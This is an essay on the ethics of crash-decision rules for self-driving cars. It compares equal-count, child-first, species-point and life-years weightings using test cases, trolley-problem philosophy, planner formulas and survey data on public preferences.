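# Crash-decision rules for self-driving cars: fewest casualties, children first, or a value for each species

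## The crash decision and the three rules proposed in 2015

In a self-driving car, software does the steering and braking. Sometimes the car will be unable to avoid a collision but still able to affect which collision it has. A crash-decision rule, fixed in advance, selects the car's path (its course of braking and steering) when every available path may harm someone. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) called such rules "moral algorithms" in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*.

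In October 2015 the computer scientist Bill Buchanan listed three possible rules for a self-driving car's crash decisions: count every casualty as one, count only children, or give each species a number of points. Official rules in some countries forbid some of these weightings, and some writers reject any rule for choosing victims.

### Why a choice of victim can arise

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, argued in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014) that even a perfectly functioning automated car will crash, because it shares the road with drivers, pedestrians and wildlife whose movements nobody can fully predict. Much of the later debate builds on this paper. Roboticists call the worst case an inevitable collision state, in which every future course of the machine ends in a collision. Goodall's example is a car boxed in at a traffic light while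 a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Better sensors would detect the truck sooner, but the car would still be unable to move out of the way.

When Goodall wrote, Google's cars had covered about 435,000 miles under close supervision, too few to show that they were safer than human drivers. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, now reports more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers had in the same areas. Crashes still happen. In October 2026 a speeding car in Atlanta struck an SUV, crossed into a Waymo's lane and hit it just after it had braked to a stop, according to the company's report to the US regulator in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The Waymo did nothing but stop in its lane, and the company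 described no choice between victims, which may well be true of most real crashes.

Goodall's second claim is that some pre-crash choices are moral. A human driver in trouble improvises, while an automated car follows logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier, with time to think. In Goodall's example, an automated car is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The car can veer left off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, for a moderate crash involving both. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works only if the bus driver corrects course. That is unlikely, and otherwise the car has a severe crash with the bus. Engineering skill can't settle which option is best, because the answer depends on how bad each outcome is and for whom.

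Philosophers discussed a simpler version of this choice long before anyone built such a car. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five workers to a track with one. Thomson, in *The Trolley Problem*, retold the story with a trolley, which gives the puzzle its usual name. In the story, anyone on the chosen track is bound to die, although Foot remarked that this would hardly ever be certain in real life.

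People disagree about how often cars will face a real choice of victim. Bonnefon and colleagues thought such cases unlikely but bound to occur once millions of automated cars are on the road. They also said the software needs a rule for these cases even if they never occur. The second point is hard to dispute, because a program still does something when it reaches a state its programmers didn't foresee. An instruction to always brake hard and stay in the lane is also a crash-decision rule, even though it doesn't compare victims.

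### How a planner compares paths

The part of the software that picks the path is the planner. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich published one with its code, which makes it a convenient example. The planner that Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe works in four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths from the car's present position and speed, and gives every road user a risk value on each path.
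2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a set maximum risk, for instance, drops to a lower level.
3. It computes a cost for each path in the best level that still has any paths in it.
4. It takes the path with the lowest cost, drives it for one time step, and starts again.

In ordinary driving, the car chooses a path by weighing risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. Once no valid path is left, it considers only risk, and a crash-decision rule applies.

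Risk in this planner is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. This product is what the following sections call expected harm. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user is likely to go. The harm is a number from 0 to 1, which the researchers fitted to US crash records using the chance of a serious injury as their yardstick. It depends mainly on how sharply the collision would change a road user's speed. For road user A, hit by road user B, the planner estimates that change as

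Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √( v(A)² + v(B)² − 2·v(A)·v(B)·cos α )

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. The fraction in front explains why a cyclist fares worse than a car: the lighter party takes most of the change. Pedestrians and cyclists also get a harm curve of their own, separate from the one for people inside vehicles.

The Munich group deliberately excluded age, sex and property damage from its harm estimate. A collision that harms no human scores zero, so an injured animal adds nothing to the estimate. Other planners also multiply probability by harm. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), for example, does this with separate figures for the risk to the car and the risk to the other road user.

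### Buchanan's three rules and a common formula

Buchanan, who headed a centre for computing, networks and security at Edinburgh Napier University, wrote for a general audience. The article first appeared on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, and several outlets reprinted it. It opens with a child running out in front of a car that has a cat on one side and a cliff on the other. Buchanan (2015), in *The ethical dilemmas of the driverless car*, then asks how to program a computer for such a moment and lists three options, without arguing for any of them:

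- Take the route with the fewest injuries, where "every living instance would be treated the same".
- Take the route with the fewest injuries to children.
- Give each human 20 points, each cat four, each dog two and each horse one, add up the points of everyone in the impact, and take the route with the lowest total.

Buchanan notes that under the third option, the car would spare a big enough group of dogs over two cats. There is no explanation of why a cat is worth two dogs, or why a dog is worth two horses.

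The number of points for a human differs between printings of the article. It is 20 in the Phys.org reprint and in Fortune's, titled *The biggest ethical dilemma with driverless cars* (Buchanan, 2015). It is 10 in the World Economic Forum's reprint, *Should we trust driverless cars to keep us out of danger?*, which leaves the other three values unchanged. It is also 10 in a mailing-list post that quotes the original, The Conversation's *Of cats and cliffs*. The article may therefore have started with 10 and changed to 20 within days, though nothing proves this. At 10 points instead of 20, it takes half as many animals to balance one person.

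All three options fit one formula. It starts from a simple function in Goodall's paper, which takes each possible outcome of a path, multiplies its severity by its probability, and adds up the results. Buchanan's rules need one more factor, a weight, which is the number a rule gives to harm to one individual. For each path, the planner computes

total = sum over all individuals of (weight × probability of being hit × severity)

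and the car takes the path with the lowest total. Severity runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for death. The rules then differ only in their weights:

| Rule | Adult | Child | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-count, all animals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal-count, humans only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Child-first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Species score | 20 (or 10) | 20 (or 10) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

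The equal-count rule has two rows because "living instance" is vague. Taken literally, the term includes plants, such as a hedge. Buchanan probably meant people and animals, but the humans-only version is closer to what most people mean by the fewest casualties.

Suppose a car has two paths. On the first, it has a 20% chance of hitting an adult, with a severity of 0.5. On the second, it has a 60% chance of brushing a child at low speed, with a severity of 0.1. Expected harm is 0.10 on the first path and 0.06 on the second, so both versions of the equal-count rule send the car towards the child. The species score does the same, with totals of 2.0 and 1.2, because it gives every human the same value. The child-first rule gives the first path a total of zero, so it sends the car towards the adult. Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling every number in a row of the table would not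 change any decision.

Buchanan's three options count injuries and add up points as if the car could predict exactly whom it would hit. The formula adds probabilities and severities, and setting them all to 1 reproduces the published rules. The formula is the fairer version to test because no planner can predict a crash with that certainty.

Equal weights do not guarantee equal treatment, because people differ in how badly a given crash would hurt them. Goodall notes that a car built to minimise damage would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, since the helmet lowers the expected injury. He also quotes crash statistics in which a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in the same collision. A planner that used such figures in its severity term would favour some people over others even with every weight set to 1. The Munich planner avoids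 this for age and sex by leaving both out of its harm estimate.

### What the 2015 rules leave open

Buchanan's list does not settle whether the people in the car count. The article raises the point only as a question: who would willingly board a car programmed to sacrifice its passengers if need be? In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) ran a planner through 683 simulated traffic scenarios in three settings: minimising only the car's own risk, only the risk to others, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average raised that risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. Ignoring the car's own risk gave the worst overall result, which suggests that leaving the occupants out altogether is a poor default. But the scenarios were mostly merges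 and turns in which the other vehicles did not react to the car, so the results are weak evidence about a crash already under way.

A second gap is that Buchanan's first two rules count injuries without weighing their severity, so a broken wrist and a death each add one to the total. The common formula includes a term for severity, but someone still has to choose its values. Goodall proposed that any rule should at least treat death as worse than injury, and injury as worse than property damage. Geisslinger and colleagues did not go that far, and explicitly left open in their model whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury.

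The third gap is how to handle ties. Exact ties will be rare under the equal-count and species rules once probabilities are included, because two sums of measured quantities are seldom equal. They are routine under the child-first rule. Every path without a child on it has a total of zero, so the rule gives the car no reason to choose a path with one adult over a path with ten. Goodall's fallback, for cases that the rules do not cover or where they conflict, is to brake and evade.

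### Five test cases

The following sections apply the rules to the same five choices. In cases 1 to 3, the car is certain to hit everyone on the path it takes and the injuries are equally severe, so only the weights matter.

1. **One adult or three cats.** This case tests whether enough animals can outweigh a person.
2. **One child aged 8 or four adults aged 40.** Here the number of victims pulls against their age.
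3. **Two cats or five dogs.** No human is at risk, so the case isolates the ranking of animals.
4. **A 95% chance of killing a dog or a 5% chance of injuring an adult.** The near-certain harm falls on the animal and the unlikely one on the person. The result also depends on how severe the adult's injury would be, which the case leaves open.
5. **A loose horse ahead or a cat to the side.** The horse has the lowest points in Buchanan's table, but hitting an animal of that size endangers the people in the car. The total for the path ahead therefore depends on whether the occupants count.

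## Fewest casualties, with every life counted as one

The equal-count rule is the simplest of Buchanan's three. A programmer who adopts it does not have to decide whose life is worth more, and a manufacturer can explain it to a customer or a court in one sentence. It also requires less of the car's sensors, which must detect living bodies but do not have to estimate anyone's age. The rule arguably serves everyone's interests, including those of the people it will harm.

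### Choosing a rule without knowing one's place

The ethicists Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that a single crash setting should bind every car. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) sets out their argument in detail before attacking it. Suppose each owner can choose whether the car protects its occupants above all else or minimises harm to everyone in the crash. An owner who picks protection does better whatever the others pick, so selfish owners pick it. Owners who would have minimised harm if others had done the same gradually switch too. Everyone then runs a higher risk than if all the cars had minimised harm. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma, and a single setting for every car would prevent it.

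The next step is to find the best common setting. Nobody knows which position they will occupy in a future crash: inside the car or in front of it, in the larger group or the smaller. Gogoll and Müller treat all positions as equally likely. On that assumption, the rule that harms the fewest people gives each person the best chance of escaping harm. As Hübner and White point out, the economist John Harsanyi had used the same reasoning in 1953 to defend utilitarianism, the view that the right choice produces the most welfare overall. With N positions, the chooser's prospects are

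expected utility = sum over all positions of (1/N × utility of that position)

which is also the average utility of the whole group. A selfish person choosing blind therefore picks the same rule as an impartial one. In test case 2, with one child on one path and four adults on the other, someone equally likely to be any of the five has an 80% chance of surviving if the car hits the child and a 20% chance if it hits the adults.

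The argument's weak point is its assumption of equal likelihood. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) used a similar idea to answer a different question, whether society should allow self-driving cars if they will kill some people who would otherwise have lived. They held that whether a decision is in a person's interest depends on the risk at the time it is made. Advice to fly rather than take a boat is still good advice if the plane crashes. But they added the condition that the change must not raise the risk for any identifiable group.

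Safer cars in general may well meet that condition, but a crash-decision rule may not. Hevelke (2016), in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, examined programming that minimises the number and severity of injuries, and identified a raised risk for certain groups as one of its central problems. A courier who cycles alone all day, for example, will be outnumbered in crash decisions more often than someone who commutes by bus. The courier probably still prefers the equal-count rule to cars that always protect their own occupants. That is a reason to accept the rule over one bad alternative, but it does not show that the rule is the best one for the courier.

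Hübner and White raise a more serious objection. The philosopher John Harris imagined a "survival lottery", in which a computer picks a healthy person at random to be killed whenever that person's organs could save two or more patients. The lottery would raise everyone's chance of living to old age, so people who didn't know whether they would be donors or patients ought to welcome it, but almost nobody does. The same reasoning would let a car drive into a roadside café to spare more people on the road. Gogoll and Müller noticed that someone has to decide who counts as "affected", but their argument provides no principled way to exclude the café's customers, because anyone is as likely to be a customer as to be in any other position.

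The strength of the comparison with organ theft depends on how one describes the car's position. Foot thought that a tram driver who must kill someone on either track owes everyone there the same duty not to kill, and should therefore kill as few people as possible. A car certain to hit someone looks much like that tram. Hübner and White reply that the designer is more like a bystander at the switch than a driver, and that people on a pavement have a stronger claim to safety because they never entered the traffic. They propose that the car minimize casualties among people already involved in the crash, without drawing in anyone else. That restriction seems right for the café. It matters less when both groups are already on the road, as they usually are in the drawings that researchers show to survey participants.

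### The count with animals and without them

The verdicts of the two versions differ sharply once animals are at risk:

| Test case | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One adult or three cats | Hits the adult | Hits the cats |
| 2. One child or four adults | Hits the child | Hits the child |
| 3. Two cats or five dogs | Hits the cats | Tie |
| 4. Dog at 95% or adult at 5% | Takes the path towards the adult | Takes the path towards the dog |
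| 5. Horse ahead or cat to the side | Tie, or hits the cat if occupants count | Tie, or hits the cat if occupants count |

The all-animals version gives a result in Case 1 that is hard to accept. Three cats outnumber one adult, so the car kills the adult. It would do the same to save two cats, or three mice if its sensors could detect them.

Peter Singer has argued for decades that species alone is no reason to discount suffering, but his principle of equal consideration of interests does not support the verdict. The principle gives equal weight to equal interests, so a given amount of pain matters as much in a dog as in a human. It does not make all lives equally valuable. Singer holds that a being with plans and hopes for the future generally loses more by dying than one without them. In the common formula, his principle would leave every weight at 1 but make the severity term higher for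 a person's death than for a cat's. The car would then normally hit the three cats in case 1, although comparable injuries to a cat and a human would still count the same.

Valuing all lives equally, simply as lives, is closer to biocentrism, the position in environmental ethics that every living thing has a worth of its own. Its egalitarian form fits Buchanan's phrase "every living instance" better than Singer's view does. But it also covers plants, so the car would have to hit a pedestrian to save the shrubs in a hedge. Counting only animals requires a further reason, presumably that they can suffer, which leads back to Singer's view and to unequal losses.

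The humans-only version avoids these results by giving animals no weight. In case 3, it ranks killing two cats and killing five dogs equally, and it would also rank killing five dogs as no worse than driving down an empty lane. A tie-break could easily fix this by choosing, among paths with equal harm to humans, the one that harms the fewest animals.

### Whether the numbers count

Both versions kill the child in case 2 because four deaths are worse than one. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that this is a reason. In the paper's main example, someone owns a supply of a life-saving drug. A man called David needs all of it to live, while five strangers need only a fifth each. Most people think the owner ought to save the five. Taurek argued against such a duty as follows:

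1. If the drug were David's, he would do nothing wrong by taking it himself.
2. If David may put his own survival first, another person may take David's side and do the same for him.
3. So the owner has no duty to save the five, unless a promise or some other special obligation creates one.

Taurek's reason is that David and each of the five stand to lose one life, and nobody stands to lose five. Minor headaches in many people do not add up to a migraine for anyone, and Taurek thought that deaths don't add up either. He thought someone rescuing valuables from a fire should save five rather than one, because objects matter for their value to their owner, whereas people matter because each of them minds what happens. If he had no special tie to any of the six, Taurek would perhaps flip a coin to give each an equal chance, and he would do so even with fifty people on one side.

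Parfit's *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) answered each part. Step 2 fails, he argued, because David is permitted to save himself, and an outsider who gives him the drug is not doing that. If step 2 were sound, an outsider would also be permitted to save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Taurek accepted this, but few others would. Parfit defended adding up losses. A person can sensibly judge that fifty headaches in one life would be worse than a migraine, and he saw no reason why "more suffering" should change its meaning when the fifty headaches belong to fifty people. He also denied that saving the larger group shows unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

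Parfit's reply is convincing on the first two points. The third leaves something over, because the child in case 2 gets no chance at all under the equal-count rule. Parfit admitted that there is something to be said for the coin, and judged that the extra lives outweigh it. A compromise is a lottery weighted by the size of each group, which Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, defends as a fair solution. A car could run any of these procedures with a random number generator. In case 2 they come out like this:

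| Procedure | Child's chance of survival | Each adult's chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest casualties | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Weighted lottery | 20% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 2.5 |

The weighted lottery and the coin toss both give the child some chance of surviving, but they add an average of 0.6 and 1.5 deaths, respectively, compared with the fewest-casualties rule. A person who could turn out to be any of the five would still choose the fewest-casualties rule.

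Taurek accepted that last kind of reasoning. In another of his examples, a volcano threatens an island, and the captain of a coastguard ship can sail first to the many people at the north end or the few at the south. Taurek allowed that the captain should go north if the islanders own the ship jointly and would have agreed beforehand to save the larger number, without knowing where each of them would be during an eruption. Gogoll and Müller made essentially the same argument forty years later. A common rule for cars on public roads is more like the coastguard ship than a private supply of medicine, so much of the dispute with Parfit doesn't apply here.

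The problem of the lone courier remains. If most islanders live permanently in the north, Taurek added, the southerners know that they will lose every time, and the policy no longer gives them an equal claim on a ship they helped to pay for. They could fairly demand a smaller contribution or some other benefit in return. Parfit similarly concluded that if a rescue service will save five subscribers before David, the five should pay David's share. For cars, the equivalent might be to keep the head-count rule but offer lower insurance premiums or better cycle lanes to the people it regularly disfavours.

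### Helmets, injuries and deaths

The examples so far have involved only deaths. Most casualties in real crashes are injuries, so "fewest casualties" is ambiguous. Suppose one path would kill one pedestrian and the other would break the legs of three. The car would hit the one pedestrian if the rule counted everyone killed or injured, but it would hit the three if the rule counted only deaths.

Under the common formula, the car's choice depends on the score given to a broken leg. If a death scores 1 and a broken leg 0.2, the three fractures total 0.6 and the car takes that path. If a broken leg scores more than a third, the three total more than 1 and the car kills the one pedestrian instead. Goodall found it problematic to put death and injury on one numerical scale. That paper ranks death as worse, which spares the one pedestrian here however many legs the other path breaks. For choices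 that the ranking leaves open, the paper suggests starting from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine, for instance in deciding who receives a transplant.

The argument from not knowing which person in the crash one would be favours counting severity in some form. Hardly anyone in that position would choose a one-in-four risk of death over a three-in-four risk of a broken leg, but a bare count of casualties favours the single death. The best argument for minimising casualties therefore doesn't support a rule that ignores severity.

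Counting severity also makes the car hit the helmeted rider in Goodall's example of two motorcyclists, because the expected severity is lower with a helmet (say, 0.5) than without one (0.8). Goodall notes that the same logic directs a car towards whichever of two vehicles has the higher safety rating. The rule therefore targets people who paid for safety and spares those who did not. He also notes that a planner which measured damage in money would hit the cheaper vehicle.

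One reply is to make the car ignore protective equipment. The two riders then tie, so the car picks between them at random, and average expected harm rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Treating the careful rider fairly therefore increases harm, in the form of worse injuries to riders without helmets.

Riders might also leave their helmets at home to avoid becoming targets. Hevelke lists bad incentives among the problems of harm-minimising programs, but this one is probably small, because a helmet protects its wearer in every crash and a car's choice between two riders must be very rare. The fairness objection applies however rarely such choices arise. Helmet wearers are an identifiable group, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin said a new technology must not raise the risk to such a group. This rule does raise it, at least compared with a version that ignores helmets.

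Severity may sometimes need to depend on how exposed someone is. Goodall lists the protection of vulnerable road users among the principles that most people share. A car that swerves away from a cyclist and into the side of a truck follows the same logic as one that spares the rider without a helmet. The cases feel different because the rider chose to go without protection. The equal-count rule doesn't account for that kind of responsibility, and changing it to do so would mean judging the victims, which the rule was meant to avoid.

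### The people inside the car

Buchanan left open how much the occupants' lives should count. Counting everyone as one also means that occupants count as much as the people outside, so a car with one person aboard should drive into a wall rather than kill two pedestrians.

Bonnefon and colleagues tested how people feel about this rule in six online surveys of US residents between June and November 2015, paying each participant 25 cents. *Science* published the results in 2016. *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the paper, gives the total as 1,928 participants.

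| Study | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | Approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it saved one pedestrian, and rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | With a family member aboard, median likelihood of buying was 19 for a car that minimises casualties and 50 for one that protects its passengers |
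| 4 | 267 | Out of 100 points, the self-sacrificing car received a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale |
| 6 | 393 | Median likelihood of buying was 59 without such a law and 21 with it |

Participants admired the car that would sacrifice them and wanted other people to own it, but they did not want to buy it themselves. They rated the sacrifice as moral even with a relative on board, with an average between 54 and 66 on a scale of 100. These survey results show the prisoner's dilemma that Gogoll and Müller described.

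The figures are limited because participants knew the outcome of each crash for certain, which no real planner can, and reported only how likely they were to buy a car, not whether they bought one. *Autonomous Vehicles an overview on system, cyber security, risks, issues* (2023) objects that participants received too little information about the casualty-minimising option, and proposes showing them both the passenger's and the pedestrian's view. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that average occupancy is well below 1.5 people per car, so the scenes with a family aboard, where reluctance was greatest, are not typical. A full car would also rarely be sacrificed under this rule, because at least five pedestrians would have to be at risk to outweigh four people inside.

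If the problem is that each buyer wants an exemption, the natural remedy is to make the rule mandatory for all cars. No manufacturer could then attract customers by promising to put their safety above everyone else's, and each person who gave up that protection would gain from others doing the same. But the last two studies suggest that people would resent the law and put off buying the cars. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the delay might lead to more deaths than the rule prevented. In a hypothetical country where self-driving cars would prevent 500 deaths a year and the equal-count rule would prevent five more, a one-year delay would lead to as many deaths as the rule would prevent in a century.

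That is a strong argument against rushing a mandate, but less clearly one against the rule itself. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that they had surveyed public opinion when the issue was very new, and that it might change. They also asked about buying a car, whereas Waymo's passengers hail one that a company owns, and may give little thought to its crash settings. Hübner and White think their restricted version would meet less resistance, because it guarantees that no car will ever target people in some positions, such as on the pavement. The guarantee doesn't cover the car's occupants, who are involved in the crash from the start.

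*Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles* proposes an "Ethical Knob" that lets the passenger choose the moral approach the car will follow. Buyers might prefer that to a mandate, but it restores the free choice of settings that produced the prisoner's dilemma, and the answers in study 3 suggest that many people with family in the car would choose to protect their passengers. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* argues for combining mandated default settings with user choice. People often keep default settings, so this might keep most cars on the common rule without forcing anyone, although the owners who changed the setting would be those most determined to put their own safety first.

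## Children first, and other weights by age

Under both versions of the equal-count rule, the car in case 2 hits the eight-year-old to spare four adults. Many people think a child's death is worse than an adult's, so the verdict troubles them. Three different rules could reflect that view, and people often run them together:

- The **child-first rule** compares only the harm to children and ignores everyone else.
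- A **finite child weight** counts a child as more than one adult, perhaps as two, so that enough adults can still outweigh a child.
- A **life-years rule** weights people by the years they would probably have lived had the crash not happened. It favours a child over a 40-year-old, but also a 40-year-old over an 80-year-old.

All three spare a child if the only alternative is to hit one adult. Their results differ when the alternative is to hit several adults.

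### What the child-first rule decides

Buchanan described the child-first rule in one line, without saying what should happen to adults. In case 2, the path towards the four adults has a total of zero, so the car takes it and kills them all, as it would forty adults. If the rule includes probabilities, the car would drive into the forty adults to avoid even a 1% chance of bruising a child, because that chance gives the other path a total above zero.

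Cases 1, 3 and 4 involve no children, so the rule does not settle them. It does not settle case 5 either, unless a child is riding in the car and the occupants count. Hitting the horse would then endanger the child, so the car would turn towards the cat.

The children-first rule therefore needs a second rule to break ties, which occur in most crashes. The humans-only count is an obvious candidate. But because it would apply only to ties, a car following both rules would still kill forty adults to save one child.

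If a children-first rule also covers occupants, a child in the back seat protects everyone else in the car. The car would hit any number of adult pedestrians to avoid a wall that might injure the child, but with only adults aboard it could hit the wall instead.

The best argument for the strict rule is probably that many adults would give up their lives for a child, even one they had never met. A rule that adults would accept for themselves does not seem unfair to them. But being willing to die for a child does not entitle anyone to sacrifice three other people. The 40-year-olds in case 2 may also have children at home, and the rule ignores what those children would lose because it counts only injuries in the crash. The rule also needs an age limit, which Buchanan did not give. If the limit is 18, a person's weight falls from 1 to 0 on their 18th birthday.

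### A finite weight or a count of years

With a finite weight for children, the car spares one child if the weight is larger than the number of adults on the other path, assuming equally severe injuries. In case 2, the car spares the child only if the weight is above four.

One estimate of the weight comes from a Swedish survey, *Should it stay, or swerve?*, in which Habla, Kataria and colleagues asked 1,317 people how to program a car when a rock falls onto the road ahead. The car could hit the rock and kill its one to five passengers, or swerve and kill one to five people on a pedestrian crossing. The average respondent would give up about 1.4 adult passengers to save one more child pedestrian, compared with 1.05 to save one more adult pedestrian.

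Respondents in the same survey wanted about six passengers saved before they would let the car kill the first child. But they wanted more than four saved before it killed the first adult pedestrian, so most of the six reflects reluctance to swerve into people on a crossing. This makes 1.4 a better estimate than six of how much extra a child counts. With that weight, the car in case 2 hits the child.

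A life-years rule takes its weights from a life table. The official US table, *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), gives an average of 71.5 more years of life at age 8, 41.0 at age 40 and 9.4 at age 80. These averages assume that death rates stay at their 2024 levels. If medicine keeps improving, these averages are too low, especially for children.

In case 2, the child would lose 71.5 years of life and the four adults 164 years between them, so the car hits the child. If the adults are 80 instead of 40, they would lose 37.6 years in total, and the car hits them. The verdict changes when the adults are in their late sixties, because four 65-year-olds have 78.8 years left between them and four 70-year-olds have 64.

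| Rule | One child or four aged 40 | One child or four aged 80 | 40-year-olds needed to outweigh the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-first | Hits the adults | Hits the adults | No number is enough |
| Child counts as two | Hits the child | Hits the child | 3 |
| Life-years | Hits the child | Hits the adults | 2 |

The life-years rule does little to protect children, because two middle-aged adults are enough to outweigh a child. It has a much larger effect on the old, since it takes eight 80-year-olds to outweigh a child.

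Life expectancy also varies by sex and race. In the table by Arias and colleagues, a 40-year-old woman has 42.9 years left and a man of the same age has 39.0. The figure is 38.2 for Black Americans aged 40 and 46.9 for Asian Americans. Between two people of the same age, a planner that used these figures would hit a man rather than a woman, and a Black pedestrian rather than an Asian one. It could use the average for everyone of a given age, but the aim of saving the most years gives no reason to ignore a known difference. To justify using the average, supporters of the rule need another principle, such as equal treatment of the sexes and races, and they then have to explain why that principle does not cover age.

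### Reasons to favour the young

The philosopher Patrick Lin imagined a car that will kill both an eight-year-old girl and an 80-year-old grandmother unless it swerves into one of them. The girl has most of her life ahead of her, including perhaps a career and a family, while the grandmother has already had these things. Few adults are as morally innocent as the girl. The grandmother might even insist that the car hit her.

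The life-years rule measures how many years a person has ahead. By the US table, the girl stands to lose more than seven times as many years as the grandmother. A separate reason to favor the girl is that the grandmother has already had a long life. Health economists call this the "fair innings" argument. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, described it as the feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of life, such as 70 years, that people who die sooner have been cheated, and that people who live longer are on borrowed time.

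*Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) uses a thought experiment to separate the two reasons. A doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients, aged 20 and 70, each of whom would live ten more years with it. Counting life-years gives a tie. The fair-innings argument favours the 20-year-old, who has lived far fewer years.

One way to turn this idea into a rule is to set an age threshold, as the philosopher John Harris proposed. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Harris set it at 70 and gave everyone below it equal priority. All five people in case 2 are below the threshold, so the car saves the four adults and hits the child. If the four adults were 80, they would already have had their fair innings, and the car would hit them instead. The rule gives a 69-year-old the same priority as an eight-year-old, but a higher priority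 than a 71-year-old.

Adler and colleagues work out a version without a threshold. They give extra weight to people whose lives as a whole have gone less well. If g is a function that rises ever more slowly, the value of saving someone is

value of saving a person = g(lifetime well-being if saved) − g(lifetime well-being if killed)

Suppose, for simplicity, that well-being is just years lived and that g is the square root. Ten extra years are then worth √30 − √20, or about 1.0, to the 20-year-old patient and √80 − √70, or about 0.6, to the 70-year-old. In case 2, saving the child is worth 6.1 and saving each 40-year-old is worth 2.7, so the four adults still outweigh the child. But outweighing the child now takes three 40-year-olds rather than two, or twelve 80-year-olds rather than eight. This fits Williams's conclusion that the fair-innings argument requires more discrimination against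 the elderly than efficiency alone would.

The best argument for the equal-count rule was that people would choose it if they did not know who they would be. The same reasoning can also favour the young. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* applies it to a ventilator that either a 20-year-old or a 60-year-old could use. Someone who might turn out to be either patient should want the 20-year-old to have it, because the 20-year-old would gain about 60 years of life and the 60-year-old only about 20.

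In the version of case 2 with 80-year-olds, a person equally likely to be any of the five can expect 14.3 more years of life if the car spares the child (a fifth of 71.5) and 7.5 if it spares the four adults (four-fifths of 9.4). Someone who cares only about surviving the crash would still want the car to spare the adults, as the head count requires. It seems more natural to care about how long one will live, and someone who does would want the car to maximize life-years by sparing the child. If the adults are 40, both people would want the car to spare the adults.

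Children's lack of responsibility is a weaker reason to give them more weight. They do not drive, and young children are poor judges of traffic. Habla and colleagues cite a study of rail accidents in which people valued a victim's life about 50% less if the victim was to blame, but made no such reduction for a careless child. That is a good reason not to lower a child's weight for running into the road, but it does not justify raising it above the weight of an adult who has done nothing wrong. Nothing in case 2 suggests that the adults did anything wrong.

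Children are also physically vulnerable, but the common formula already includes this in its severity term, so giving them a higher weight for the same reason would count it twice. Old people are fragile too, as Goodall's crash statistics showed, so vulnerability is a weak reason to favour the girl over the grandmother.

### How Swedish respondents weighed ages

Arguments about age and priority often end without agreement. Williams (2001), in *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, described two people who each ask how the other would like to be in their position. One has paid for health care all their life and is now too old to be a priority. The other has a child who cannot get treatment because an older patient has paid more tax. Williams suggested finding out how much of one aim people would give up for the other.

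A road safety survey did much the same for age. For *Are Some Lives More Valuable?*, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2003) posted a questionnaire to 2,500 randomly chosen Swedes aged 18 to 65 and analysed 1,382 replies. Each respondent chose between two road projects seven times. Each project would save between one and ten people from one of four age groups, either drivers or pedestrians, but the youngest group, aged 5 to 15, included only pedestrians. The researchers then estimated the weights that best explained the choices, using the midpoint of each age range.

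| Age of pedestrian | Years left | Weight if only lives count | Weight if every year counts equally | Weight from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.3 | 1 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 52.4 | 1 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 32.9 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 70 | 14.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All the weights are relative to a 70-year-old pedestrian. They fall with age, so a plain count of lives doesn't fit the answers, but they fall more slowly than a plain count of remaining years predicts. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson found that life-years fit well only if each future year counts for a few percent less than the one before. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) is therefore nearly right to summarise the survey as showing that life-years, rather than lives, mattered most.

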